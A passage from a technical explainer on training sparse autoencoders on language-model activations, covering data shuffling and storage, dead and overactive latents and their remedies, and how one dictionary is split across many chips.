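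Both methods read and write in long continuous stretches. Leaving the data in place and fetching one random item at a time is extremely slow, though it seems simpler. The Jane Street post reports timings for 220 million examples of 9 KB each, somewhat smaller than a Gemma 2 9B activation. Fetching them all in random order from compressed files would have taken 2.75 years, while shuffling in two passes and then reading the result took about a day. The gap was smaller with uncompressed data on local solid-state drives, but sequential reading was still 48 times faster than random reading.

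The post also describes two ways to save a pass. The program that creates the data can write it straight into piles, so the first pass adds almost no work. The training job can do the last shuffle as it loads each pile, because it has to read the data anyway.

Anthropic's figure of 100 TB, which corresponds to 100 billion activations of 1 KB each, doesn't match the paper it refers to. The size of each activation is consistent with the paper, since 512 numbers at two bytes each take 1,024 bytes, but the count is not. Bricken and colleagues describe taking 250 tokens from each of 40 million stretches of text, which makes 10 billion activations, or about 10 TB, and they used just over 8 billion of them. The larger figure may cover data for several experiments, or it may be a mistake. The team trained the subject model on 100 billion tokens, so someone could have confused the two counts. With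 10 TB, the first method would read 1 PB under the same memory assumption, and two passes of the later method would read 20 TB. That fiftyfold improvement would still be enough to turn days into hours.

### Does the shuffle need to be perfect?

Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) shuffled activations within buckets of about a million rather than across the whole dataset, and Gemma Scope 2 kept this method. A bucket from one site of Gemma 2 9B takes about 13 GiB, so it fits in one machine's memory. DeepMind stored the activations in files of similar size, 10 to 20 GiB each. If each file holds one bucket, the machines can shuffle without exchanging data.

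The drawback is that each batch is less varied. If documents average about 1,000 tokens, a bucket contains about 1,000 documents, and a batch of 4,096 tokens has around four tokens from each. In a perfectly shuffled dataset of 8 billion tokens, almost every token in the batch would come from a different document. The job also trains for about 244 consecutive steps on the same thousand documents before moving to the next bucket. A concept that appears in only one document in a million would turn up many times within a few minutes of training and be absent for hours afterwards.

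Lieberum and colleagues speculate that a perfect shuffle wouldn't significantly improve the results, but they didn't check this systematically. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* also uses a buffer of a million tokens, which it describes as "reasonably uniform".

Some indirect evidence suggests that shuffling matters less than expected, at least late in training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), Karvonen fine-tuned finished SAEs to preserve the subject model's predictions, which requires whole sequences in their original order and so rules out shuffling. Batches of two 1,024-token sequences gave nearly the same scores on a standard set of SAE tests as batches of 32. But the fine-tuning lasted only 25 million tokens and began with SAEs that had already learned their latents, so it doesn't show that a new SAE could learn equally well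 from two sequences at a time.

### Reading fast enough

A language model trains on tokens, which take up almost no bandwidth. An SAE trains on activations and does comparatively little arithmetic on each one, so it gets through them quickly. At the 45 milliseconds per batch in DeepMind's timing example, an SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B would need 59 MB per batch, or 1.2 GiB per second. Lieberum and colleagues likewise give a figure of over 1 GiB per second for one SAE on that model. The corresponding text would need less than 0.4 MB per second. At 45 milliseconds per batch, the 8 billion activations last about a day.

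Narrower dictionaries need data even faster. The activation for one token takes 4d bytes, and dense training on it takes 12nd FLOP, so training does 3n operations per byte. A dictionary with 16,384 latents does an eighth as much arithmetic per byte as one with 131,072, so it would need almost 10 GiB per second to keep the same eight chips equally busy. A dictionary with 16.8 million latents does 128 times as much arithmetic per byte as the one in DeepMind's example, so disk speed is less likely to be the limit. Read speed is therefore mainly a problem for a suite of many dictionaries of modest width, like DeepMind's.

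DeepMind also trained several dictionaries on each site at once, with different sparsity levels or other settings. If five jobs like the one in the timing example each read the disks separately, they would need about 6 GiB per second in total, even though they all use the same data. Lieberum and colleagues describe a system of shared data servers that reads the data once for all of them. Each site has several servers that read in parallel, each from its own continuous slice of the dataset. A server keeps a fixed number of batches in memory and sends them to training jobs on request, while fetching new batches from disk to replace the oldest.

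The jobs run at different speeds because wide dictionaries take longer per step, some jobs crash, and some sometimes lose chips to more urgent work. The servers keep going rather than wait for the slowest job, since waiting would leave all the others idle. Each job records which batches it has processed. When a job has fallen behind, the servers can go through the dataset again and supply the batches it missed.

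Jobs running at different speeds may therefore train on different data, or on the same data in a different order. Lieberum and colleagues consider the gain in efficiency well worth this drawback. These differences make comparisons within the suite slightly less clean, because two dictionaries with different sparsity settings may also differ in their training data or its order.

Groups without such a system use simpler methods. The post *training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* describes a program that trains from files in cloud storage. Several processes download the files in parallel and write the activations into one large block of shared memory, which the training process reads. The shared block is necessary because separate Python processes normally can't access each other's memory.

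### Storing less

Storing each activation in fewer bytes would reduce both the disk space and the read speed required. DeepMind uses four bytes per number. *Llama Scope* uses bfloat16, a two-byte format, for its activations and all its computation, and cites DeepMind's own comparison, in which the two formats performed similarly. *CLT-Forge* reduces storage by up to a factor of 3.6 by using one-byte numbers and then ordinary file compression.

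Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, looked at whether compression changes what an SAE learns. Yeung stored the same activations in different formats, trained a TopK dictionary on each copy, and counted how many latents from the full-precision dictionary had a close counterpart in the new one. Two latents count as counterparts if their activity on the same tokens has a correlation above 0.9. For one layer of GPT-2 small, an early and very small OpenAI model, the results were:

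| Change from the original run | Latents with a close counterpart |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One value in a million changed by the smallest possible amount | 70.5% |
| Two-byte numbers | 60.6% |
| Half-byte numbers, after rescaling each coordinate | about 38% |
| A different random seed | 23.0% |
| Half-byte numbers, with one scale per token | 15.6% |

With two-byte numbers, 60.6% of latents had a counterpart, but an almost imperceptible change to the data did nearly as much damage, and a new random seed did far more. SAE training is so unstable that this share means little without such controls. Compared with them, even half a byte per number is acceptable if the program first rescales each coordinate across the dataset. Without rescaling, a few coordinates with very large values use up most of the 16 available levels, and small differences in the others are lost. Reconstruction error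 would not have revealed the difference between formats, because it barely changed from the two-byte format to one of the half-byte formats, while the share of latents with a counterpart fell from 60.6% to 37.6%.

Yeung's runs were small, using at most 328 million activations including repeats, and the comparison covers only latents active on more than one token in a thousand. The main reason to build a wide dictionary is to capture rare concepts, so the comparison leaves out the latents that a large laboratory would most want to preserve.

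Another option is to store fewer activations and use each one several times. Bricken and colleagues advised against it: they found that not repeating data was important for the best results, and they list repeated passes over the same data among the things that seem to make more latents stop activating. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested the question directly on Llama-3.1-8B. They held the total amount of training fixed and varied how much of it consisted of repeats, from none to 128 passes over a small buffer. Very small buffers gave clearly worse reconstructions, and extra passes didn't make up for the missing variety. Above a certain size, however, the buffer was nearly as good as fresh data throughout. With 1.28 billion training activations in total, these were the smallest buffers that came within half a percentage point of the best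 explained variance:

| Latents | Different activations needed | Reduction in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64× |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32× |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16× |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8× |

In a smaller set of runs, automated interpretability scores for the latents also changed little beyond buffers of about this size. The pattern held for other layers, three Qwen3 models, and both TopK and JumpReLU. These results conflict with Anthropic's advice only if Anthropic's repeated data came from a large enough set.

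The required buffer doubles when the dictionary's width doubles, at about 1,200 activations per latent. One would expect this from Anthropic's results on concept frequency. If a dictionary with n working latents can learn concepts that occur about once in n tokens, a buffer of 1,200 × n tokens contains roughly 1,200 examples of the rarest ones. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has an 85% chance of being missing from a buffer of 160 million, and repeating the buffer won't add it, but a dictionary with 128,000 latents probably wouldn't have learned it anyway.

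For Gemma Scope's dictionaries of 131,072 latents, a buffer of 160 million activations would have reduced storage from 100 TiB per site to about 2 TiB. That may be optimistic, because in Koriagin and colleagues' experiments the buffer needed at this width was still growing with the length of training, and DeepMind trained for six times longer than they did. The saving would be much smaller for the largest dictionaries. At 1,200 activations per latent, OpenAI's 16 million latents would need about 20 billion different activations, half of the 40 billion used for training. This is only a rough guide, because it extends the rule to a dictionary 128 times wider than any in the experiments, but it suggests that repeating activations won't remove the need for very large datasets at the widths that frontier models seem to require.

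## Why do many dictionary entries stop activating during training?

A latent learns only from the tokens on which it is active. In a wide dictionary, many latents stop activating early in training and stay inactive. Researchers usually call a latent *dead* if it hasn't activated in the last 10 million tokens.

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. When a latent's value is zero, its direction adds nothing to the reconstruction, so changing the direction wouldn't affect the error. Slightly changing its encoder weights normally wouldn't either, because the activation rule would still output zero. Both gradients are therefore zero. If a latent is inactive on every token, the reconstruction loss doesn't update its weights, and it can become active again only if other parameters change.

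Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two ways a dictionary entry, or latent, can stop activating. The encoder's value for the latent can be negative on every token, so ReLU always sets it to zero. In a TopK SAE, the value can instead be positive but never among the k largest.

Wider dictionaries make both more likely, because each latent gets fewer chances to activate. Suppose a dictionary has 16.8 million latents, with 32 active per token. The average latent is then active on one token in about 524,000, or 19 times in 10 million tokens. With 131,072 latents, it would be active about 2,400 times. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of latent frequencies roughly follow a bell curve, so a minority of frequent latents pulls the average up, and most latents are rarer than average. In the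 larger dictionary, a latent 19 times rarer than average would activate about once in 10 million tokens, which is already at the limit.

At that limit, the definition of a dead latent becomes unreliable. A latent that activates once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not activating in a given stretch of 10 million, so some latents in the largest dictionaries may count as dead when they are only rarely active.

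### How many latents die, and what they waste

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different widths on Claude 3 Sonnet. The share of dead latents rose with width and reached 65% in the largest dictionary, which had 29 million more latents than the middle one but only 9 million more live ones.

At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in tests on GPT-2 small when they used no remedies. With the remedies described below, only 7% were dead in their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. That left about 15.6 million working latents, a third more than Anthropic had in a dictionary twice as large.

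A dead latent uses as much memory as a working one and, in dense training, as much computation. By the end of Anthropic's largest run, nearly two-thirds of the arithmetic went to dead latents. For the GPT-4 dictionary, with the activation size assumed earlier, a 90% death rate would have wasted about 370 billion of its 412 billion parameters and 5.9 TB of training memory. OpenAI's software skips most multiplications by zero, but the encoder must still compute a value for every latent to find the largest values.

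The dictionary also represents fewer concepts than its width suggests. Gao and colleagues report substantially worse reconstructions when many latents are dead. Simon and colleagues add that the remaining latents have to compensate, so one latent may represent several unrelated concepts, which is the problem the SAE was supposed to solve.

### Restarting latents: resampling and ghost gradients

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues addressed this problem with *resampling*. At intervals during training, the program identifies the latents that have stopped activating and finds directions in which the SAE reconstructs the data badly. It then resets the dead latents' weights to point towards those directions.

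The results varied. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda tried a simpler version that gave dead latents new initial weights without this targeting. About 60% of his latents ended up active on fewer than one token in 10,000. In the Anthropic dictionary he compared them with, 4% were dead and 7% were that rarely active. He thought the simpler resampling might explain the difference but wasn't sure. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training their baseline ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 small, and these generally had no more dead latents than their TopK dictionaries. Resampling wasn't enough at larger widths. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, reported in January that the share of dead latents grew with width and could easily pass 50% in very large SAEs.

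The same edition introduced *ghost gradients*, which give dead latents a training signal of their own instead of restarting them. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It computes the ordinary reconstruction and the remaining error, x − x̂.
2. It runs the SAE again with only the dead latents, defined here as those inactive for 2 million tokens, and replaces ReLU with an exponential function.
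3. It scales their combined output to half the length of the remaining error.
4. It computes the squared difference between this output and the error, rescales the result to match the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and adds it to the total.

The exponential is always positive and always has a nonzero slope, so even a latent with a very negative encoder value gets a gradient. The output is deliberately too short, which usually pushes the encoder values up until the latents become active in the ordinary way.

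Anthropic reported that ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none, and gave results at least as good as resampling for the same number of working latents. The method roughly doubled the compute, but it could still be worthwhile. If half the latents would otherwise die, a dictionary half as wide trained with ghost gradients has as many working latents as the full-width one trained without them, for about the same compute.

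The advantage of ghost gradients didn't last. In February, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had treated every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse, which suggested that the team didn't fully understand why the method worked. Ghost gradients had also helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. In March, Anthropic wrote that several earlier improvements no longer produced meaningful gains after other changes and bug fixes. It added notes to the January and February posts linking to the March post for its revised view of ghost gradients.

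### Keeping latents alive from the start

By April 2024, Anthropic had dropped both methods, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. Its new recipe made several changes at once:

- Directions could have any length, and the L1 penalty took that length into account. The team believed this was the most important change.
- The encoder started as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially detected the same direction that it added to the reconstruction.
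- The sparsity penalty started at zero and rose to its full strength over the first 5% of training. With the default of 200,000 steps, that gave latents 10,000 steps to find a useful direction before the full penalty applied.

A short calculation shows why the second change helps. Take one latent with an encoder row w and a direction d, both of length one, and let z = w · x be its positive value on an activation x. Adding zd to an empty reconstruction changes the squared error from ‖x‖² to

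$$\lVert x - zd\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2z(d\cdot x) + z^2$$

If d equals w, then d · x is z, and the error falls by z². If d is an unrelated random direction in a high-dimensional space, it is nearly perpendicular to x, so the error rises by about z². Training would then push the latent towards zero before its direction had time to improve.

Anthropic hadn't tested each change separately, so the April post can't show how much each contributed. The low death rate also didn't carry over to Claude 3 Sonnet. The post says that the recipe worked "without issues" up to single-digit millions of latents, but a month later Templeton and colleagues reported 35% dead at 4 million, using what they describe as the April method. Neither document explains the difference, though Claude 3 Sonnet was presumably larger than the models in the earlier tests. The paper says only that better training might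 reduce the number of dead latents.

### OpenAI's auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues also initialised the encoder to the decoder's transpose, and combined this with an *auxiliary loss* called AuxK, a simpler relative of ghost gradients. The program marks a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. On each token, it takes the dead latents with the largest encoder values, typically 512 of them, and uses them to predict the error left by the main reconstruction:

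$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

Here z_dead contains the values of the selected dead latents, with zeros everywhere else, and α is typically 1/32.

In the recipe example from the first section, TopK with k = 2 leaves an error of (0, 0, 0.2) because it drops the faint sarcasm. Suppose the sarcasm latent is dead and its encoder value on this token is only 0.1. The dead latents then reconstruct the error as (0, 0, 0.1), so the auxiliary loss is 0.01, and α reduces its contribution to about 0.0003. Training can lower this loss by raising the encoder value towards 0.2. The latent would still rank below French and cookery here, but it would be more likely to be selected on a token where sarcasm is one of the two strongest concepts.

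AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute, far less than ghost gradients, because it reuses the values the encoder has already calculated for every latent, including the dead ones. In OpenAI's software, that calculation takes up most of the compute. At large scale, the auxiliary loss very occasionally came out as NaN ("not a number"), a value that spreads through later calculations and can ruin a run. The program sets the auxiliary loss to zero whenever this happens.

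The evidence for both remedies comes from dictionaries with 2 million latents and 32 active per token, trained on GPT-2 small. With either remedy or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply at first and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the combination. In a separate test with a narrower dictionary, the matched initialisation also substantially improved reconstruction.

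The 7% dead-latent rate for GPT-4 is harder to interpret because OpenAI lacked the compute to train that dictionary until it stopped improving, and more training might have revived more latents. Comparing it with Anthropic's 65% isn't a controlled test of the remedies, since the two dictionaries also differ in subject model, activation rule and training length.

Anthropic later adopted an inactivity signal too. The JumpReLU recipe in its *Circuits Updates* (2025) adds a penalty whenever a latent fails to reach its threshold, which the team found "extremely helpful" against dead latents. The penalty has to be tiny, because a latent that is active once in 500,000 tokens incurs it on all the others. The recipe also uses a sample of data to set each latent's starting offset so that about 10,000 latents are active per token at first. In a dictionary of a million latents, each would start out active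 on about 1% of tokens. The sparsity penalty then rises throughout training. The post doesn't report how many latents died, and the team again hadn't tested every choice separately.

### Why some models lose far more latents than others

The same training settings can produce very different shares of dead latents on different models. Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. In the worst cases, most latents were dead before training began.

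They trace this to coordinates that stay large on every input. If μ is the average activation, the encoder's value for latent i at the start of training is

$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the content. In their example, one coordinate is always about 1,000, and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with an encoder weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets about 10 added on every input and is always active. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about 10 subtracted and is never active. A large average therefore produces both dead latents and permanently active ones.

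The ratio of the average's length to the typical size of the variation, which they call γ, predicts how many latents start dead. For ReLU, the share is Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 in a test on 100,000 inputs. A similar formula covers TopK. For 8,192 latents with 64 active, the two give:

| γ | Share never above zero | Share never among the 64 largest |
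|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99% |

The formulas assume that the variation is normally distributed, which is only approximately true of real activations. Even so, across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with measured ReLU deaths and 0.89 with measured TopK deaths.

Training revives the two kinds of dead latents at different speeds. In experiments on synthetic data with γ = 20, latents that had only ranked too low revived within about 200,000 steps, as the active ones shrank and stopped outranking them. Latents with negative values revived only as the shared offset b_pre moved towards the average, and never revived when the researchers froze that offset. With γ at 30 or above, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

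This also shows a limit of OpenAI's auxiliary loss, AuxK. It applies ReLU to the dead latents' values, so a latent with a negative value gets no gradient from it. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly stops other latents from dropping below zero during training. By contrast, the exponential in Anthropic's ghost gradients can, in principle, give latents with negative values a gradient.

The simplest remedy is to start b_pre at the average activation, which adds no computation during training. This reduced the initial share of dead latents from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, a protein model, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold 3. OpenAI's recipe already started b_pre at the geometric median, a robust version of the average. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe set all offsets to zero and had no shared offset in the encoder. If a latent in that design is inactive on all the training data, none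 of the parameters that determine its value receive a gradient, so it stays inactive. This difference between the recipes might explain part of the gap between 65% and 7%, but only if Claude 3 Sonnet's activations have a large average, and Anthropic hasn't published that average.

### Is the problem solved?

The problem of dead latents is nearly solved for dictionaries of ordinary width on language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. AuxK also works on some other data. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to the vectors that search systems use to compare texts, AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. But the 95% interval on the 38 was ±116 across three runs, so the outcome still depended heavily on the random seed.

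Keeping latents active is still difficult in very sparse dictionaries. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that AuxK took significantly longer to revive latents when fewer were active per input, especially in wide dictionaries, and that some of the sparsest dictionaries never got all their latents working. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from artificial data, found more dead latents at an L0 of 15 in two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, despite the auxiliary loss. BatchTopK selects the largest values across a whole batch instead of for each token. The problem was worse in Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing width.

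Starting from the average doesn't always work either. On Evo 1, a DNA model, 58% of latents were still dead after training with Simon and colleagues' remedy. Four of the 4,096 directions contained 99% of the variation in the model's activations, so latents pointing in other directions never had activations among the largest. Rescaling the model's activations to vary equally in every direction prevented these deaths.

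Dead latents can also destabilise the rest of the dictionary. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes runs on SmolLM3-3B, a small open language model, whose reconstructions collapsed during training. The paper attributes the instability to dead latents that were resampled but kept their old thresholds. Every run that also reset the thresholds stayed stable for as long as it was recorded, while every run that didn't became at least partly unstable.

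None of these newer results comes from a dictionary with tens of millions of latents on a frontier language model. The lowest published share of dead latents near that scale appears to be OpenAI's 7%, from 2024. The problem would be harder with wider dictionaries. If a dictionary had a billion latents and 32 were active per token, each would activate once every 31 million tokens on average. A test that counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activating would classify most of them as dead, even if they all worked.

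### Latents that are active too often

Some latents have the opposite problem and activate too often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent *dense* if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. A latent that is active this often seems unlikely to represent one specific concept, and on each of those tokens it counts toward the small number of latents allowed to be active.

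In early 2024, Anthropic tried to stop the L1 penalty from shrinking active latents by replacing it with a penalty based on the tanh function. This function levels off, so a strongly active latent is penalized little more than a moderately active one. Reconstructions improved for the same number of active latents, often by a wide margin, but the latents were much harder to interpret, and many more of them were active very often, some on over 10% of tokens. The team tried a wide range of settings without fixing this and put the idea aside. The 2025 recipe used a tanh penalty again, combined with JumpReLU.

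Gao and colleagues found that dense latents also become common when k is too large. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 numbers each, and dictionaries trained on them with 512 latents active per token had many dense latents and were noticeably less interpretable. With that many active latents, the SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions that explain the most variance and using them on nearly every token.

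Some dense latents, however, track real properties of the text. Dictionaries trained in different ways on GPT-2 small repeatedly had the same two most frequent latents. One is active on about 40% of tokens and becomes more active later in the text, while the other is active on about 35% and becomes less active. Every token has a position, so a latent that tracks position should be active often. Another common latent responds to repetitive sequences such as lists of dates, although many of its weaker activations make no sense. Some dense latents are also paired with a latent that points in almost exactly the opposite direction and has no interpretable meaning. Gao and colleagues conjecture that this second latent cancels mistaken activations of the first, which would make it a product of imperfect training.

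Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 directly penalises latents that are active on a large share of tokens. An ordinary L0 penalty counts how many latents are active on each token, regardless of which ones, so a hundred latents that are each active on 1% of tokens add as much to the penalty as one that is always active. The main penalty in Gemma Scope 2 grows with the square of the difference between the number of active latents and a target, so it corrects dictionaries that are too sparse or too dense. A second penalty applies only to high-frequency latents, and each latent's frequency is estimated as the share of the batch on which it is active. Because this share changes in jumps, training uses the same approximate gradient that JumpReLU already uses for its thresholds.

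Overactive latents are much easier to detect than dead ones. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, the size DeepMind used, a latent with a frequency of 10% is active about 410 times. A latent that is active once in 524,000 tokens appears in only one batch out of 128 on average, so activations have to be counted over many batches to detect that it has stopped.

### Does a working latent mean anything?

A latent can pass the 10-million-token test and still be useless. The very rare latents in Nanda's replication counted as alive, but he couldn't interpret them, and removing them lowered the SAE's score for preserving the model's predictions only from 92% to 91%. There were many of them, but 97.5% had encoder weights pointing in nearly the same direction. Anthropic's explanation is that these latents never learned a useful direction to add to the reconstruction, so training pushed each one down whenever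 it was active, until it depended almost entirely on a few neurons that are weakly active on all text. *SynthSAEBench* likewise found that some of its "dead" latents were occasionally active, and suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

Anthropic's original 2023 method also frequently produced nearly identical latents when the dictionary was large. These duplicates would count as alive but add no new concepts. Gao and colleagues found that 93% of the latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were alive, but they acknowledge that many of the activations don't yet fit a single clear meaning.

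The number of working latents still matters for coverage, as Anthropic's results on rare concepts showed, but lowering the death rate doesn't necessarily make the dictionary better. Simon and colleagues checked dictionaries trained on ESM3 against 187 known biological concepts. Starting from the average activation nearly eliminated dead latents, and a dictionary of 2,048 latents then captured 100 of the concepts, while an ordinary one four times as wide captured 73. Rescaling each activation separately, another common preparation step, cut the dead share from around 75% to about 20%, but the resulting dictionary captured fewer concepts than the one with no remedy.

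## How is one dictionary trained across hundreds of chips?

By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary needs about 6.6 TB of memory during training, so no single chip can hold it. Smaller dictionaries may fit on one chip but train too slowly. In both cases, engineers divide the work by giving each chip either different tokens or different latents.

In *data parallelism*, every chip holds a copy of the whole dictionary and calculates gradients from its own share of the tokens in a batch. The chips then average their gradients so that every copy receives the same update. The averaging uses an *all-reduce*, which adds up arrays of numbers across all the chips and gives each chip the total.

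*Tensor sharding* gives each chip different latents. Every chip processes the whole batch but holds only a slice of each weight matrix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the two ways of slicing a matrix that this requires. In an SAE, each chip holds the encoder templates and decoder directions for its own group of latents. It computes those latents without communicating with other chips and adds up their contribution to the reconstruction. An all-reduce then sums the partial reconstructions across chips.

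In the recipe example from the first section, three chips could hold two latents each. With JumpReLU and x = (3, −1, 0.2), the chip holding the French and code latents produces (3, 0, 0), the chip holding law and cookery produces (0, −1, 0), and the chip holding sarcasm and chemistry produces (0, 0, 0). The all-reduce sums these outputs and gives every chip (3, −1, 0), the same reconstruction as before.

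Each chip can then compute the gradients for its own latents. Only the offset b_pre needs a gradient from all the chips, and this is a single vector of d numbers for the whole batch. Sharding a language model requires more communication during the backward pass because each layer passes gradients to the one before it, whereas an SAE's input is a recorded activation, so there is no earlier layer to train.

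### Too few layers for the usual methods

Engineers also use two other methods to train large language models. *SpikingBrain* (2025), a report on training language models, describes *pipeline parallelism*, which places successive groups of layers on different chips. *Fully sharded data parallelism* (FSDP) saves memory by storing only a slice of every layer on each chip. When the computation reaches a layer, the chips gather its full weights from each other, use them and then discard them. In a network with 100 layers, each chip needs only about a hundredth of the weights in full at any moment, and it can fetch the next layer while computing the current one.

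Gao and colleagues found that neither method can be applied to SAEs because they have so few layers. A pipeline could have at most two stages, the encoder and the decoder. FSDP would have to assemble the entire encoder on every GPU. At the activation size assumed earlier, the GPT-4 dictionary's encoder has 206 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take 412 GB, about as much memory as five H100s have.

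The lack of depth also makes it harder for chips to communicate while they compute. In a deep network, chips can exchange the gradients of one layer while they calculate those of the next. OpenAI's software copies data to the GPUs and exchanges encoder gradients while other work runs, but Gao and colleagues call the improvement small.

### Comparing the traffic

For an SAE, tensor sharding usually moves far less data between chips than data parallelism does. DeepMind trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, using batches of 4,096 tokens. With data parallelism, the chips would exchange a gradient for each of a dictionary's 940 million parameters, or 3.8 GB per step at four bytes each. With sharding, they exchange a reconstruction of 3,584 numbers for each token, or 59 MB per step.

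In general, data parallelism exchanges 2nd numbers per step and sharding exchanges Bd, where B is the number of tokens in the batch. The activation size cancels out, and the ratio is 2n/B:

| Dictionary | Batch | Gradients | Reconstructions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents, Gemma 2 9B | 4,096 | 0.47 GB | 59 MB | 8 |
| 131,072 latents, Gemma 2 9B | 4,096 | 3.8 GB | 59 MB | 64 |
| 16.8 million latents, GPT-4 (assumed size) | 131,072 | 1,650 GB | 6.4 GB | 256 |

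These are the sizes of the arrays. In both methods, each chip sends up to about twice that much data with the usual all-reduce algorithm.

For language models, data parallelism normally moves less data than sharding, and *SpikingBrain* lists low communication overhead among the advantages of data parallelism. The difference from SAEs comes from the batch size and the shape of the network. GPT-3 has about 1.8 billion parameters per layer and was trained on batches of 3.2 million tokens. Sharding typically needs four all-reduces per layer, each with 12,288 numbers per token. If every chip processed the whole batch, sharding would move nearly 90 times as much data as data parallelism. An engineer who followed the standard advice for language models would therefore choose the wrong method for a wide SAE.

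### DeepMind's rule

Lieberum and colleagues trained most of Gemma Scope on groups of 8 TPUv3 chips, and some of the widest dictionaries on 4 or 16 newer TPUv5p chips. They used as much data parallelism as possible for the narrowest dictionaries, which have 16,384 latents, and as much tensor sharding as possible for all the wider ones.

The exception comes from the transfer of data to the chips, which the table doesn't include. Activations first arrive in the memory of an ordinary computer, the *host*, which copies them to the chips. With sharding, each of the eight chips needs the whole 59 MB batch, while with data parallelism each needs only its own eighth, about 7 MB. As with disk reads, the narrow dictionary needs its data eight times as fast as one with 131,072 latents, so with sharding the host would have to send more than 10 GB per second to each chip.

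DeepMind's team recommends the smallest degree of data parallelism at which copying a batch from the host takes slightly less time than the training step. At an intermediate degree, eight chips could form two groups of four, each with a complete dictionary and half the batch. Each chip would receive 29 MB instead of 59, but it would also have to exchange gradients for its quarter of the dictionary, which come to 0.94 GB at the larger width. Another drawback for wide dictionaries is that data parallelism leaves each chip with fewer tokens, so the chip does less arithmetic for each weight it fetches from main memory.

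With these settings, DeepMind's 45-millisecond step for a dictionary of 131,072 latents ran at about half the chips' peak speed, according to both DeepMind's own figure and the 12nd rule. Data parallelism would have been much slower. Assuming each chip could exchange a round 100 GB per second, exchanging gradients would add at least 38 milliseconds to every step, while exchanging reconstructions adds less than one.

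A utilisation of 50% is respectable, but utilisation measures how busy the chips are, not how much of their work is necessary. The 12nd count includes every multiplication by an inactive latent, so software that skips those multiplications can be faster even at lower utilisation.

### OpenAI's 512 slices

Gao and colleagues combined data parallelism with tensor sharding and divided their 16-million-latent dictionary 512 ways. Each slice has 32,768 latents, fewer than many academic dictionaries. With the activation size assumed earlier, the figures per GPU are:

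| Contents | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and Adam's running averages for 805 million parameters | 12.9 GB |
| Smoothed average of the weights | 3.2 GB |
| Encoder outputs for a batch of 131,072 tokens, at two bytes each | 8.6 GB |

About 25 GB would leave most of an 80 GB GPU free, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the choice of 512. Using more slices also reduces the arithmetic each GPU does, and temporary arrays take up memory too. If OpenAI trained several copies of the sharded dictionary in parallel, each copy would process only part of the batch, so the encoder outputs would take up less memory.

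With JumpReLU, each GPU can check its own latents against their thresholds, but the k largest values that TopK keeps can be on any of the 512 GPUs. Before decoding, each GPU therefore sends its candidates to all the others, an operation called an *all-gather*.

To guarantee the right answer, every GPU would have to send its own k largest values for each token, because the k largest overall could all be in one slice. With k = 32, each GPU would receive 512 × 32 = 16,384 candidates per token and discard all but 32. Each candidate takes six bytes for its value and position, so a batch of 131,072 tokens would produce 12.9 GB of candidates, twice the size of the reconstructions.

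OpenAI limited each slice to a *capacity factor* of 2, which means that it can send twice its average share. A dictionary on four GPUs with k = 8 illustrates the effect. The average share is two latents per GPU, so each sends its four largest:

| Where the eight largest values are | What the GPUs select |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 and 1 | The correct eight |
| 6, 1, 1 and 0 | Four from the first GPU and four from the others, two of which don't belong |

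In the second case, the first GPU's fifth and sixth candidates never reach the other GPUs, and the next-largest values from those GPUs replace them. If the winners were spread at random, this would happen to about 11% of tokens. The limit halves the number of candidates the GPUs exchange per token, from 32 to 16. With 512 slices, it reduces that number 256-fold, from 512k to 2k, which cuts the 12.9 GB to 50 MB.

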